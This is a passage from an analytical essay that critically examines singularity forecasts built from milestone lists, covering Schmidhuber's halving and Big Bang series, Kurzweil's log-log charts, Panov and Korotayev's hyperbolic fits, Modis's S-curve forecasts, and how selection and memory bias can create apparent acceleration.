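Schmidhuber attached an error bar of "not much more than 10 percent" to each date. If that means a tenth of the time left before Ω, it allows about 4,100 years either way at the first step, 64 years at 1400 and 4 years at 2000. Greek democracy and the first steam engines fall well inside their windows, but some other events don't. The window around 1400 runs from 1336 to 1464, which includes the great Chinese voyages and Gutenberg's press but not the Reformation, which began in 1517, or the Mongol Empire at its largest, in the thirteenth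 century. The Web is also outside its window, since it came 10 years before the step at 2000, a quarter of the 40 years left. In the computing series, the Web falls exactly on a step, at 1990.

With a margin of 10% on either side of every halving step, an event placed at random on a logarithmic timeline would have a 29% chance of matching a step. Schmidhuber could also choose from many events for most of the steps. He himself asked whether the acceleration is only a by-product of how people remember the past, and he repeated the question in an update of the paper (Schmidhuber, 2012).

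### A series that starts at the Big Bang

In 2014 Schmidhuber found a longer pattern, which he describes in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). He repeatedly divides the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang by four, and each result is the time from a milestone to Ω, which is again "2040 or so". Each interval is therefore 1/4 of the previous one instead of 1/2.

| Years before Ω, as he rounds them | Event |
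|---|---|
| 3.5 billion | Life on Earth |
| 900 million | Mobile, animal-like life |
| 220 million | Mammals |
| 55 million | Primates |
| 13 million | Hominids |
| 3.5 million | Stone tools |
| 800,000 | Controlled fire |
| 200,000 | Anatomically modern humans |
| 50,000 | Behaviourally modern humans, who begin to colonise the world |
| 13,000 | Agriculture and first settlements |
| 3,300 | Population explosion in the Iron Age |
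| 800 (13th century) | Guns and rockets in China |
| 200 (mid-19th century) | Industrial revolution, modern medicine, fertiliser |
| 50 (about 1990) | End of the Cold War, the Web, the roots of modern AI |
| 13 (about 2030) | Cheap AIs with the power of a human brain |

This series is more constrained than the other two, because astronomers measured its starting point and Schmidhuber needed only a ratio and an end date. He puts most of the error bars below 10%. But he reports trying thirds, fifths and "harmonic proportions" before settling on quarters, and each extra ratio gave him another chance to find a match. Halving fails at the first step, because half of 13.8 billion years is 6.9 billion, and the Earth had not formed by then.

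Several developments appear in both this series and the one in lifetimes, including modern humans spreading over the world, agriculture, guns in China, the germ theory of disease and the Web. The Big Bang series puts each of these five about 29% further from Ω. It dates guns to about 1218 and agriculture to about 11,100 BC, while the series in lifetimes dates them to about 1400 and 8200 BC. With a margin of 10% of each date's distance from Ω, the two ranges for each development don't overlap, so no exact date for any of the five fits both series. Most of them can seem to fit both because they were long processes. People took up farming over thousands of years, and a forecaster can pick the part of that period that suits the series.

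### What the series implied for 2015, 2020 and 2030

All three series end around 2040, but their steps after 2000 differ. The computing series has steps at 2015 and mid-2027, and the series measured in lifetimes has steps at 2020 and 2030. The Big Bang series has none between about 1990 and 2027.

Schmidhuber expected a "radical change" to come in 2015 and said that some computers would by then match the brain in raw computing power. In his 2003 paper *The New AI*, he also guessed that the change would involve universal learning algorithms and the kind of search used by a Gödel machine, his design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite would help. This had not happened by 2022, when he wrote in his history that such mathematically optimal AIs were still not practical and that working AI relied on neural networks instead.

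In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, Schmidhuber forecast that by about 2020 many computers would have substantially more raw computing power than human brains. Whether they did depends on how much computing a brain does, and estimates of that differ enormously. The forecast assumed that computers became about 1,000 times faster per euro every decade. By 2022 he was describing a tenfold fall in the price of computing every five years, or a factor of 100 per decade. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes 15 years rather than 10.

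Schmidhuber asked whether, in about 2030, practical Gödel machines would start a "runaway evolution" of superminds that keep improving themselves. His Big Bang series has a milder event in the same period, the arrival of cheap AIs with human brain power, a forecast he attributes to "many" people. The exact interval puts this event 12.9 years before 2040, in early 2027. In 2022, and again in the 2023 magazine article *AI and the (Really) Big Picture*, Schmidhuber gave the year as roughly 2030. The December 2025 revision of his history, *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, gives 2029. In that revision he also writes that artificial general intelligence requires mastery of the physical world, and that no robot can yet do a plumber's job. Cheap machines with a brain's computing power could therefore arrive on time and still fall short of what he calls true AI.

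### Whether an unnamed milestone can fail to arrive

Schmidhuber suggested in 2006 that the pattern might predict the timing of the next revolution but not its details. A forecast like that is hard to get wrong, because something important happens in most years. A defender could, for example, match 2015 to that year's very deep neural networks, which Schmidhuber's history treats as a landmark, and 2020 to the pandemic or the language model GPT-3. The forecast is even harder to get wrong if a match with any of the three series counts, because about three-quarters of the time between the middle of 2012 and the start of 2031 lies within 10% of a step in at least one of them.

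Many people would name the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the AI milestone of the period, but it falls in the longest gap between those windows. It came almost three years after the step at 2020, an error of about 15% of the time then left before the convergence date. That is too large for a strict margin of 10%. But the Web counts for the step at 2000 with an error of 25%, and a margin that wide would easily include ChatGPT.

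Schmidhuber reasonably defends the series by arguing that people need time to recognise a milestone. He pointed out that very few people in 1985 foresaw the Web, and that the importance of recent events is harder to judge. A milestone from 2015 might not be recognised until 2035. But this defence makes the series harder to test as it nears its end, because the intervals shrink while the time needed for hindsight stays the same. If historians need 20 years, they can't judge the 2020 step until 2040 or the 2030 step until 2050, ten years after the series should have converged.

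A forecaster could avoid much of this by fixing the rules in advance. For example, the forecaster could commit now to a single series and a margin of error, and later have historians who have not seen the series list the main turning points since 1990. If those turning points fell between the dates in the series as often as on them, the forecast would have failed, even though nobody had named the milestones beforehand.

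## Milestone lists on logarithmic scales: Kurzweil, Panov and Korotayev

Schmidhuber chose his own milestones, so he can be accused of picking the ones that fit. Ray Kurzweil faced the same accusation. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether such trends came from connecting an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil defended himself by using lists that other people had drawn up.

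### Kurzweil's pooled lists

Kurzweil (2006) described the method in a lecture. He took fourteen lists of key events in biology and technology (his book counts fifteen). They included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. Most of the compilers were not writing about acceleration.

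Kurzweil plotted each event on logarithmic scales, with years before the present on the horizontal axis and years until the next event on the vertical axis. The points lie close to a straight line. They spread out a little because the lists differ on matters such as when agriculture and language began.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, also printed a version of his chart based on 27 canonical milestones. The forecaster Theodore Modis had produced these by grouping events from several lists into clusters and averaging the dates in each. They run from the first stars of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the human genome, 5 years before 2000. This version is the easiest to check because Modis published the dates. The source note to Kurzweil's first chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, lists the scientific papers he used but not the date he gave each event.

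The line slopes at 45 degrees, so the wait between one milestone and the next is a roughly constant share of the time from the earlier milestone to the present. In Modis's list the share averages about half and ranges from 34% to 90%. Life began 4 billion years ago and the next milestone followed 2 billion years later, which is 50%. Agriculture began 11,000 years ago and the next milestone followed after about 6,100 years, or 55%.

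The chart shows that the events on these lists crowd together towards the present at a fairly steady rate, but not whether that pattern comes from history or from the compiler's choices. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) points out that the same line appears whenever a compiler spaces events evenly along a timeline marked in powers of ten. If each milestone is k times as long ago as the next, an event t years ago is followed by one t/k years ago. The interval between them is t(1 − 1/k), which is always the same share of t.

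### Why a chart of "years ago" converges on today

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's first chart stopped about 30 years before the present. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He asked why Kurzweil put the singularity 40 years away when the trend suggested it was imminent.

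The horizontal axis causes this convergence because it measures time back from today. If each milestone arrives after half the remaining time before the present has passed, they converge on the present. Anyone who uses this axis has therefore chosen today as the convergence date before plotting any events. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening in 1800.

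Six of Modis's milestones are enough to test this. The table shows how long before 2000, and then before 1800, each one occurred. Each percentage is the time from a milestone to the next one, divided by the time from that milestone to the reference date.

| Milestone | Date | Years to next | Years before 2000 | Share | Years before 1800 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 9000 BC | 6,100 | 11,000 | 55% | 10,800 | 56% |
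| Writing, first large states | 2900 BC | 2,460 | 4,900 | 50% | 4,700 | 52% |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 440 BC | 1,000 | 2,440 | 41% | 2,240 | 45% |
| Fall of Rome, rise of Islam | AD 560 | 901 | 1,440 | 63% | 1,240 | 73% |
| Printing, Renaissance | 1461 | 314 | 539 | 58% | 339 | 93% |
| Steam engine | 1775 | – | 225 | – | 25 | – |

On log-log axes, a straight line fits the milestones well with either reference date, accounting for 98% of the variation when the date is 2000 and 97% when it is 1800. If we extend each line to one year before its reference date, the next milestone is due within about nine months on the first chart and about two years on the second, which is more or less now in both cases, as Kelly said.

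But the two lines differ in slope. Moving the reference date to 1800 reduces the slope from 0.96 to 0.84, because the share climbs to 93% by the end. This suggests that 1800 is too early, and a careful observer at the time might have noticed. Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near therefore holds for the way Kurzweil drew the chart, but it doesn't rule out a real convergence date detectable in the data.

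Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a forecaster can extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear. He wrote that the charts were meant only to show that acceleration had happened. He is right that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show future dates. But this means the charts provide no date, despite the title "Countdown to Singularity", and his own dates of 2029 and 2045 must depend on forecasts of computing power.

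Dating events in "years ago" causes another, smaller problem. Korotayev found signs that Modis had compiled early versions of his list a few years before 2000 and had not updated all the dates. An error of a few years is negligible for the first stars but large for the last milestone on the list, which is only five years old.

### Panov's series

A forecaster can look for the date that makes the shares most nearly equal instead of choosing one in advance. For the six milestones in the table, that date is around 2100. The years 2000 and 2200 make the shares almost as equal, so the milestones barely constrain the date.

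The Russian physicist Alexander Panov applied this approach to a much longer series. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, listed 19 "biospheric revolutions", counting human civilisation as part of the biosphere. They begin with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and include the spread of oxygen, the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, agriculture, the fall of Rome and the spread of steam power. The last is the information revolution of 1950. He fitted them with the same law that others have applied to fossil lineages, in the form

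t_n = t* − T/aⁿ

where t_n is the date of revolution number n, t* is the convergence date, T is the length of the whole period, and a is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before. The computer could adjust all three constants. The best fit had a = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years, so each phase lasted about 37% as long as the previous one.

Panov acknowledged that no exact method exists for selecting the revolutions and called his list a hypothesis. He also thought that each date could move by up to 30% of its distance from the present without harming the analysis. That is true of the overall pattern but less so of the convergence date, because the last revolution, dated 1950, could then move by about 16 years, which is roughly the whole margin of error he gave for t*.

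Panov called the formula a description, not a theory, and warned against using it for serious predictions of the far future or reconstructions of the distant past. But he extended it one step back, to the chemistry that came before life. The formula implies that this stage lasted between 5 and 7 billion years, longer than the Earth has existed, while geological evidence allows less than 0.2 billion years for it on Earth. Panov suggested that the chemistry had taken place on older planets and that life had travelled here. That could be true, but a simpler explanation is that the pattern doesn't extend back before the events he fitted it to, and it may not extend past them either.

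### Korotayev's two fits

The historian Andrey Korotayev applied a single method to both lists in 2018. He turned each interval into a rate, then used a computer to fit the date and the exponent as well as the numerator. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

| List | Milestones | Fitted rate per year | Convergence date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
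| Kurzweil and Modis | 27 | 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 20 | 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Panov's list has 20 milestones here because Korotayev used the Russian version, which ends with the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991. Both exponents are so close to 1 that each formula is nearly a simple hyperbola.

Korotayev also fitted an exponential curve to the Kurzweil and Modis list, but its R² was only 0.2755. Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential, and the only straight line he allows forecasters to extend is an exponential trend plotted on a linear time axis. His own milestones do not form a straight line when plotted that way. Korotayev remarks that Kurzweil's book shows a hyperbola a few pages after the milestone charts, but that Kurzweil apparently never noticed that the two had the same shape.

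The date depends more on the fitting method than on which of the two lists a forecaster uses. The two lists gave Korotayev dates only two years apart, but Panov had obtained 2004 from almost the same data that gave Korotayev 2027. Panov fitted the time left before t* against each milestone's number in the sequence, while Korotayev fitted the rate of milestones against the time left. The two methods would agree on a perfect series, but on this one their dates differ by 23 years.

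The recent intervals also give different convergence dates. In Korotayev's simplified formula for the Kurzweil and Modis list, the time from any milestone to convergence is 2.054 times the wait for the next milestone. The 45 years between 1950 and 1995 imply convergence in 2042. The 50 years between 1900 and 1950 imply 2003, the 125 years before that imply 2032, and the 314 years from printing to the steam engine imply 2106. The year 2029 is a compromise between these dates.

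### How independent the two lists are

Korotayev at first had serious doubts about both lists, and he still has many complaints about the choice of milestones and their dates. He began to take the lists seriously only when they gave nearly the same equation. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew about the other's list. The lists had no sources in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists and 9 were Russian translations.

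The lists also differ in content, at least for the distant past. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. For example, Panov leaves out the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, which Modis includes.

The lists are much more alike from agriculture onwards:

| Turning point | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 9000 BC | 10,000–7000 BC |
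| Writing, first states | 2900 BC | 4000–3000 BC |
| Greek thinkers, Buddha | 440 BC | 800–500 BC |
| Fall of Rome, rise of Islam | AD 560 | AD 400–630 |
| Printing | 1461 | 1450–1550 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | – |
| Transistor and DNA (Modis), information revolution (Panov) | 1950 | 1950 |
| Internet (Modis), global information (Panov) | 1995 | 1991 |

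Eight of Modis's last nine milestones have a counterpart in Panov's list. Both men evidently drew on the periods historians commonly use to divide the past. The convergence date depends on the recent milestones and hardly at all on the older ones, where the lists are independent. Because both lists have a milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s, they were likely to give similar dates.

Panov's list was also less independent of the hypothesis than Korotayev's account suggests. For human history, Panov followed the periods set out by the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. By Panov's own account, Diakonov had already described history as accelerating toward a singularity in the near future. Kapitza had proposed that the phases shorten by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Panov's factor of 2.67 is within that range, as one would expect if he took his dates from people who had already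 found the pattern.

Kurzweil's two charts provide no further confirmation, since he presents Modis's canonical milestones as a grouping of the same pooled lists.

### What an R² of 0.999 is worth

The R² of 0.999, extraordinary by the standards of most historical research, comes in large part from the enormous range of the data. The intervals run from 45 years to 6 billion years, and R² compares the scatter around the curve with that whole range. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) made the same complaint about the look of Kurzweil's chart, on which doubling or halving a value barely moves the point.

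If 27 dates were chosen at random on a logarithmic timeline from ten billion years ago to five years ago, plotting them as Kurzweil did would give an R² of about 0.97. The time from an event to the next one can never be longer than the time from that event to the present, and in a list that covers such a range it is rarely much shorter, so the points have to lie near the diagonal. Panov's kind of plot has a similar weakness, because the number of milestones so far can only rise and the time left can only fall. Nineteen random dates on a logarithmic scale, put in order and numbered, would also lie close to a straight line, with an R² of about 0.96.

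The points are not independent either. Each date except the first and last ends one interval and starts the next, so moving it lengthens one interval and shortens the other. The two quantities being compared, the rate and the time left, are also calculated from the same dates.

Still, the difference between an R² of 0.9989 and one of 0.97 is larger than it looks. The intervals in Modis's list typically miss Korotayev's curve by about 20%, while those in a random list would typically miss by a factor of nearly three. The milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but some of that evenness comes from how Modis made the list, because combining nearby events into one cluster removes the shortest intervals. R² doesn't measure how much of the rest comes from history.

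R² is also a poor guide to the convergence date because it barely changes when the date does. If we repeat Korotayev's fit to the Kurzweil and Modis list with the date fixed at 2000, R² falls from 0.9989 to 0.9986. With the date fixed at 2100, it falls to 0.9984.

### Korotayev's case for a slowdown

Korotayev reads the date of 2027 or 2029 as a sign that the long acceleration must give way to something else, not as a forecast of an explosion. He thinks the pace of change has already begun to slow. His main evidence is that world population, which had followed a hyperbola towards 2027 for centuries, left it in the early 1970s. He puts the turning point at 1973 for both population and economic output, and argues that the milestones have followed the same course.

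The historian Akop Nazaretyan drew the opposite conclusion from much the same literature. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), he wrote that independent calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers pointed to a crucial global turning point around the middle of the century. Korotayev replied that they did not. He said that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, had not calculated a date, and that Kurzweil had not formally tried to extend the hyperbola. Panov had calculated a date, but it was 2004. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, had arrived at 1981 and thought that change had been slowing since.

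Korotayev's objection to Nazaretyan is convincing, but his own case for a slowdown goes further than the two fits support. A hyperbola that matches the data up to the 1990s does not show what trend replaced it. His argument depends on milestones behaving like population, and if Bellina and colleagues are right that the two hyperbolas describe different processes, population is weak evidence about milestones. Korotayev also cites research on slowing innovation and economic growth. Korotayev (2025) repeats the argument with the same equations in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, but the innovation studies cited there date from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT and the AI advances that followed.

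The two readings make different predictions. If the acceleration continued after 1995, Korotayev's formula for the Kurzweil and Modis list puts the next milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026, and historians should eventually recognise four turning points since the internet that belong on the same list. If the pace stayed where it was between 1950 and 1995, they should find none before 2040.

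Korotayev has since given other dates. In an interview with HSE University, he said a singularity had already occurred in 2018 and the world was now slowing down. He expected another wave of acceleration to begin in 2030 and lead to another singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

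## The same lists read as an S-curve: Theodore Modis

Theodore Modis, the physicist who compiled the canonical milestones that Kurzweil reprinted, found a slowdown in these lists before Korotayev did. He thinks the milestones trace the steep part of an S-curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he concluded that change had been fastest around 1990 and that major milestones would soon begin to arrive further apart.

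### From dates to a bell-shaped curve

Modis first tried 20 milestones that he and some colleagues had chosen, but critics said the choice could be biased. He then pooled 302 dates from 13 lists, most compiled by other people, and sorted them into time bins that widen towards the past. He used the clusters to define 28 canonical milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

He wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world, meaning roughly how much harder the world became to describe. Nobody can measure that directly, so he inferred it from the dates. He defined a milestone's importance, I, as the complexity it adds, ΔC, multiplied by the time until the next milestone, ΔT. He then assumed that all canonical milestones are equally important, because each is among the greatest of all. If I is 1 for every milestone, then

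ΔC = 1/ΔT

For example, the cluster containing nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and the transistor came 45 years before the internet, so it added 1/45 of a unit, or about 0.022.

These values stay close to zero for billions of years and then shoot up, so no logistic curve fits them against calendar time. Modis plotted them against the milestone's number in the sequence instead. He fitted a "logistic life cycle", the bell-shaped curve that shows how fast an S-curve is rising at each point:

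ΔC(x) = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Here x is the milestone number, M is the ceiling of the S-curve, α is its steepness, and x₀ is its midpoint, where the bell peaks.

The change of axis also changes what "exponential" means. If complexity grows exponentially with milestone number, each wait between milestones is a constant fraction of the one before. The exponential curve that Modis rejects is therefore the pattern that Korotayev calls a hyperbola.

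### The forecast of 2002

The midpoint of the 2002 fit was 27.89, just before milestone 28, the internet. The curve gave successive waits of 38, 45 and 69 years for the next three milestones. Modis counted from 2000 and got 2038, 2083 and 2152. He later counted from 1995, the internet's date in the list, and got 2033, 2078 and 2146.

The exponential fit gave waits of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and so on, with all remaining milestones arriving in less than 26 years. Modis considered this absurd, which was one of his two reasons for preferring the logistic curve. The other was that the logistic fit had a confidence level of 70%, against 30% for the exponential. These percentages come from separate tests, so they are not the odds on each curve. Each is the chance of seeing at least this much scatter if that curve were the true one, and neither is low enough to rule out its curve.

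The most recent data were the weakest. Of the other lists, only Carl Sagan's covered the twentieth century, so Modis added one of his own. Clusters from the last hundred years often contained a single event, so he had no spread of dates from which to calculate an error and assigned them an average error instead. Modis (2012) conceded in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the better fit and the position of the last point were "weak arguments" for the logistic curve.

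### Adding AI to the list

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis repeated the exercise for human history alone, starting with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago. He combined three of the old lists with a few suggestions from scientists, including two Nobel laureates, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. The 128 events formed 14 clusters. The last is AI, which he dated to 2023.

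| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Renaissance, printing | 1458 | 311 | 0.0032 |
| 10. Industrial revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.0079 |
| 11. Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.0182 |
| 12. Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.0227 |
| 13. Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.0357 |
| 14. AI | 2023 | 29 (forecast) | 0.0350 (forecast) |
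| 15. | 2052 (forecast) | 40 (forecast) | 0.0250 (forecast) |
| 16. | 2092 (forecast) | 71 (forecast) | 0.0140 (forecast) |
| 17. | 2163 (forecast) | 147 (forecast) | 0.0068 (forecast) |

The fitted midpoint is 13.75, between the internet and AI, and R² is 0.985. To date the next milestone, Modis takes AI's complexity from the curve, 0.0350, and inverts it to get a wait of 1/0.0350 = 28.6 years, which puts the milestone in 2052. The two after that come in 2092 and 2163. His published constants give AI a slightly higher complexity, about 0.038, which would move the next milestone up to 2049.

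Modis counts AI as arriving ten years early. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, an update written before ChatGPT, he still expected the next milestone around 2033 and suggested it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. He now treats AI as a milestone by itself and has moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to the cluster expected around 2050. A stricter judge could say the 2033 cluster has not arrived yet.

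If AI does count as a milestone, it came 28 years after the internet. The logistic curve had predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential 13, so the logistic forecast was closer. The exponential fit also predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and Modis saw none in those years. This is a success for Modis, but it is evidence against only the particular exponential he fitted.

However, Modis's 2002 fit placed the peak around 1990. The later fit's midpoint of 13.75 is three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI, or about 2016. With 23 years of further data, the date of fastest change moved forward by about 26 years. Modis describes the two results as compatible, because the internet turned out to be only slightly before the top of the curve. But if the acceleration had not ended, one would also expect the estimated peak to move forward about as fast as time passes.

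### What equal importance assumes

Under Modis's formula, the internet added about 15,000 times as much complexity as the domestication of fire, because the next milestone came after 28 years instead of 433,000. His claim that the milestone of 2052 will add less complexity than AI means only that a longer wait will follow it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet, but by 2025 he expected it to add slightly more. What AI does affects these estimates only through the date of the next milestone.

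Whether complexity is peaking at all depends on the assumption. If AI is three times as important as the internet and the next milestone comes after 29 years, AI would have added 3/29, or about 0.10 units, nearly three times the highest value on the fitted curve. Complexity would still be rising steeply, even with milestones on exactly the dates Modis forecasts.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) calls the assumption that milestones are equally important a simplification, but defends it by saying that he chose only events that reshaped human development. That makes it plausible that the milestones are broadly similar in importance, but it doesn't make them similar enough to distinguish a wait of 29 years from one of 15, as the forecast requires.

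He also has a theoretical reason to expect a bell shape. Cream resting on coffee is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture of the two, but the swirls in between are complicated. He thinks society may likewise pass through a stage of greatest complexity as its disorder increases. The comparison gives no date, because nobody knows how far along the process is. In 2002 he took the symmetry of the curve to mean that the universe was about halfway through its life, with another 15 billion years left. Yet his 2025 paper describes the end of the universe as a state in which black holes have evaporated, which would take far longer.

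### A peak at the edge of the data

Modis can't assign AI a value until the next milestone arrives, so he fitted the curve to 13 points, all of which lie before its midpoint of 13.75. Sandberg and Armstrong (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that S-curves tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the midpoint to after it. According to *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, this is because whatever will eventually slow the growth has almost no effect on the early data. A forecaster has to guess both how strong the slowing effect will be and what form it will take. The article compares several curves that start out alike and end up far apart.

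The R² of 0.985 is weak evidence for an S-curve over an exponential. Every value before the Renaissance is practically zero on this scale, so the fit depends on the last five waits. An exponential fitted to the same 13 values also reaches an R² of about 0.98, though it fits the earliest waits badly.

A logarithmic scale gives the early waits more influence. With a constant ratio fitted to all 13 waits on that scale, each wait is about 44% of the one before, and the wait after the internet should have been 13 years instead of 28. That difference is most of the evidence for a slowdown. But the same fit gives about 4,300 years for the wait after the wheel and writing, when the actual wait was about 2,200. Because the fit is off by a factor of two elsewhere in the list, a similar miss at the end is weak evidence of a slowdown.

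Modis replies that he got nearly the same dates when he used only the 56 events that appear at least twice in his data. The midpoint was 13.71, R² was 0.980, and the next milestones fell in 2050, 2085 and 2142. He adds that the new bell-shaped curve is as wide as the one from 2002, even though he had dropped the prehuman milestones and revised many dates. He says leaving out early milestones makes little difference because the trend is purely exponential until the Renaissance. To the objection that people forget old events, he answers that the most important milestones are likely to be remembered.

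These checks show that the result doesn't depend on the details of the early list. They are much less useful for dating the peak, since the 56 events are a subset of the 128 and both versions end with the same dates for the internet and AI. In a more independent check, Modis fitted his curve to 13 evolutionary transitions chosen by another writer, Richard Coren, and the midpoint fell around 1860. That is 130 years before 1990, a large error for dating the peak. Modis called the agreement exceptionally good given how few events Coren had used, but admitted that it was partly luck.

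### Whether the next milestone can wait until 2050

Events could plainly contradict this forecast, which is an advantage over Schmidhuber's series. The fitted curve's maximum is about 0.038, equivalent to a wait of 26 years for the next milestone. A milestone in 2040 would give AI a value of 1/17, or 0.059, about 50% above that maximum. By the end of 2026, AI systems were proving famous open conjectures and doing a growing share of AI research. If historians counted that as a new milestone, the wait after AI would be three years and AI's value would be 0.33, nearly nine times the maximum.

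Modis could reasonably put such events in the same cluster as the AI of 2023, since he already groups the telephone, Einstein and the First World War in one cluster with an average date of 1896. But each later event added to the AI cluster would move its average date and therefore change the forecast. He also cannot easily argue that people need decades to recognise a milestone, because he says they recognised the internet and AI at once.

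He also attributes the slowdown to slower population growth. By his fit, the yearly increase in world population was greatest in 1997, about 25 years before the peak in complexity, and he suggests that this is how long people take to grow up and start contributing. The argument assumes that people do the inventing. If AI systems take over much of the research, the number of young adults becomes a poorer guide to the number of inventions. In his 2026 paper, Modis forecasts a cluster of milestones around 2050, but he calls the milestone method a heuristic and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

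### The dispute with Kurzweil

Modis's broader objection to Kurzweil is that natural growth always meets a ceiling, so every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve. In his 2012 chapter he calculated that the two become easy to tell apart once growth reaches 13% of the ceiling, when the exponential is 15% above the matching S-curve. He argued that a trend begins to transform society at roughly this stage. He estimated that American oil production, microchips and world population did so at between 7% and 13% of their ceilings. From that point each could grow by a factor of 14 at most, which he thought far too little for a singularity.

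Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves. He thinks a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, and that any overall ceiling is too distant to matter before the singularity. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object that Modis relies on the S-curve as uncritically as Kurzweil relies on the exponential. An S-curve suits quantities with a built-in maximum, such as the share of people who use a product, but the whole of history has no known maximum. Even when there is a maximum, the forecast can be wrong. In 2005 Modis calculated that internet use in the United States would level off at 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini put internet use at about 92% and still rising.

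### Several turning points in place of one

Modis's data can also be read as a series of S-curves. In the 2002 study he picked out seven, from the formation of the galaxy to modern science. The modern science curve rose mainly from about 1460 to 1900 and centred on the steam engine, after which complexity grew at a high but fairly steady rate. He drew the curves by eye because each covered too few milestones for a proper fit. He expected the next step to lead downwards, but a step to a faster pace had followed each of the first six curves after it levelled off, so the series gives no reason to expect the seventh to be the last. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explores this alternative, with smaller logistic curves nested inside larger ones.

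In 2011 Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas asked in the title of a paper how many singularities are near. According to Modis, they studied profound changes in society over shorter periods than his, some driven by technology and others by people alone. He cites their work as support for a coming fall in complexity. But several turning points don't have to produce a general decline, because one kind of change can slow down while another speeds up. This would be hard to detect with Modis's method, which groups events of every kind into the same clusters and fits them with a curve that can have only one peak.

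## What selection and memory do to a list of milestones

Kurzweil, Panov, Korotayev and Modis all worked from lists made in the late twentieth century or soon after. The compilers knew more about recent centuries than ancient ones, and they may have counted recent events as milestones more readily. If so, their lists would show acceleration even if history had moved at a steady pace, and compilers in any earlier century would also have found acceleration leading up to their own time.

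### Equal space for each doubling of age

Schmidhuber raised this objection to his own series. He suggested that individuals and societies may give the same amount of memory to longer and longer stretches of time as they look further back, so events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago.

Suppose a history book has room for one milestone in each doubling of age. The table shows where the milestones fall in a book written in 2000 and in one written in 1500.

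| Years before the book | Book written in 2000 | Book written in 1500 | Years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 720 | 220 | 640 |
| 640 | 1360 | 860 | 320 |
| 320 | 1680 | 1180 | 160 |
| 160 | 1840 | 1340 | 80 |
| 80 | 1920 | 1420 | 40 |
| 40 | 1960 | 1460 | 20 |
| 20 | 1980 | 1480 | 10 |

The intervals halve each time. After the last row they add up to 10/(1 − 1/2) = 20 years, so each series converges on the year its author wrote the book.

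A list of milestones can show acceleration even if history didn't accelerate. If one great event occurred every ten years, there would be 64 of them between 1,280 and 640 years before the book, and two between 40 and 20 years before it. An author who keeps one event from each period leaves out 63 of the older events and only one of the recent ones. Using a computer to choose the convergence date, as Korotayev did, doesn't restore the missing events.

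In this simple form, the memory hypothesis predicts convergence on the date when the list was compiled, but most forecasts fall later. Schmidhuber wrote in 2006 about convergence in 2040, and Korotayev got 2027 and 2029 from lists that end in the 1990s. A small change to the hypothesis can account for the later dates. A book can list only so many recent events, so its level of detail has to stop rising at some point. If compilers give equal space to each doubling of "age plus 30 years", the milestones converge 30 years after the book. But no independent evidence supports the figure of 30, so a defender of the lists can fairly object that critics chose it to fit the forecasts.

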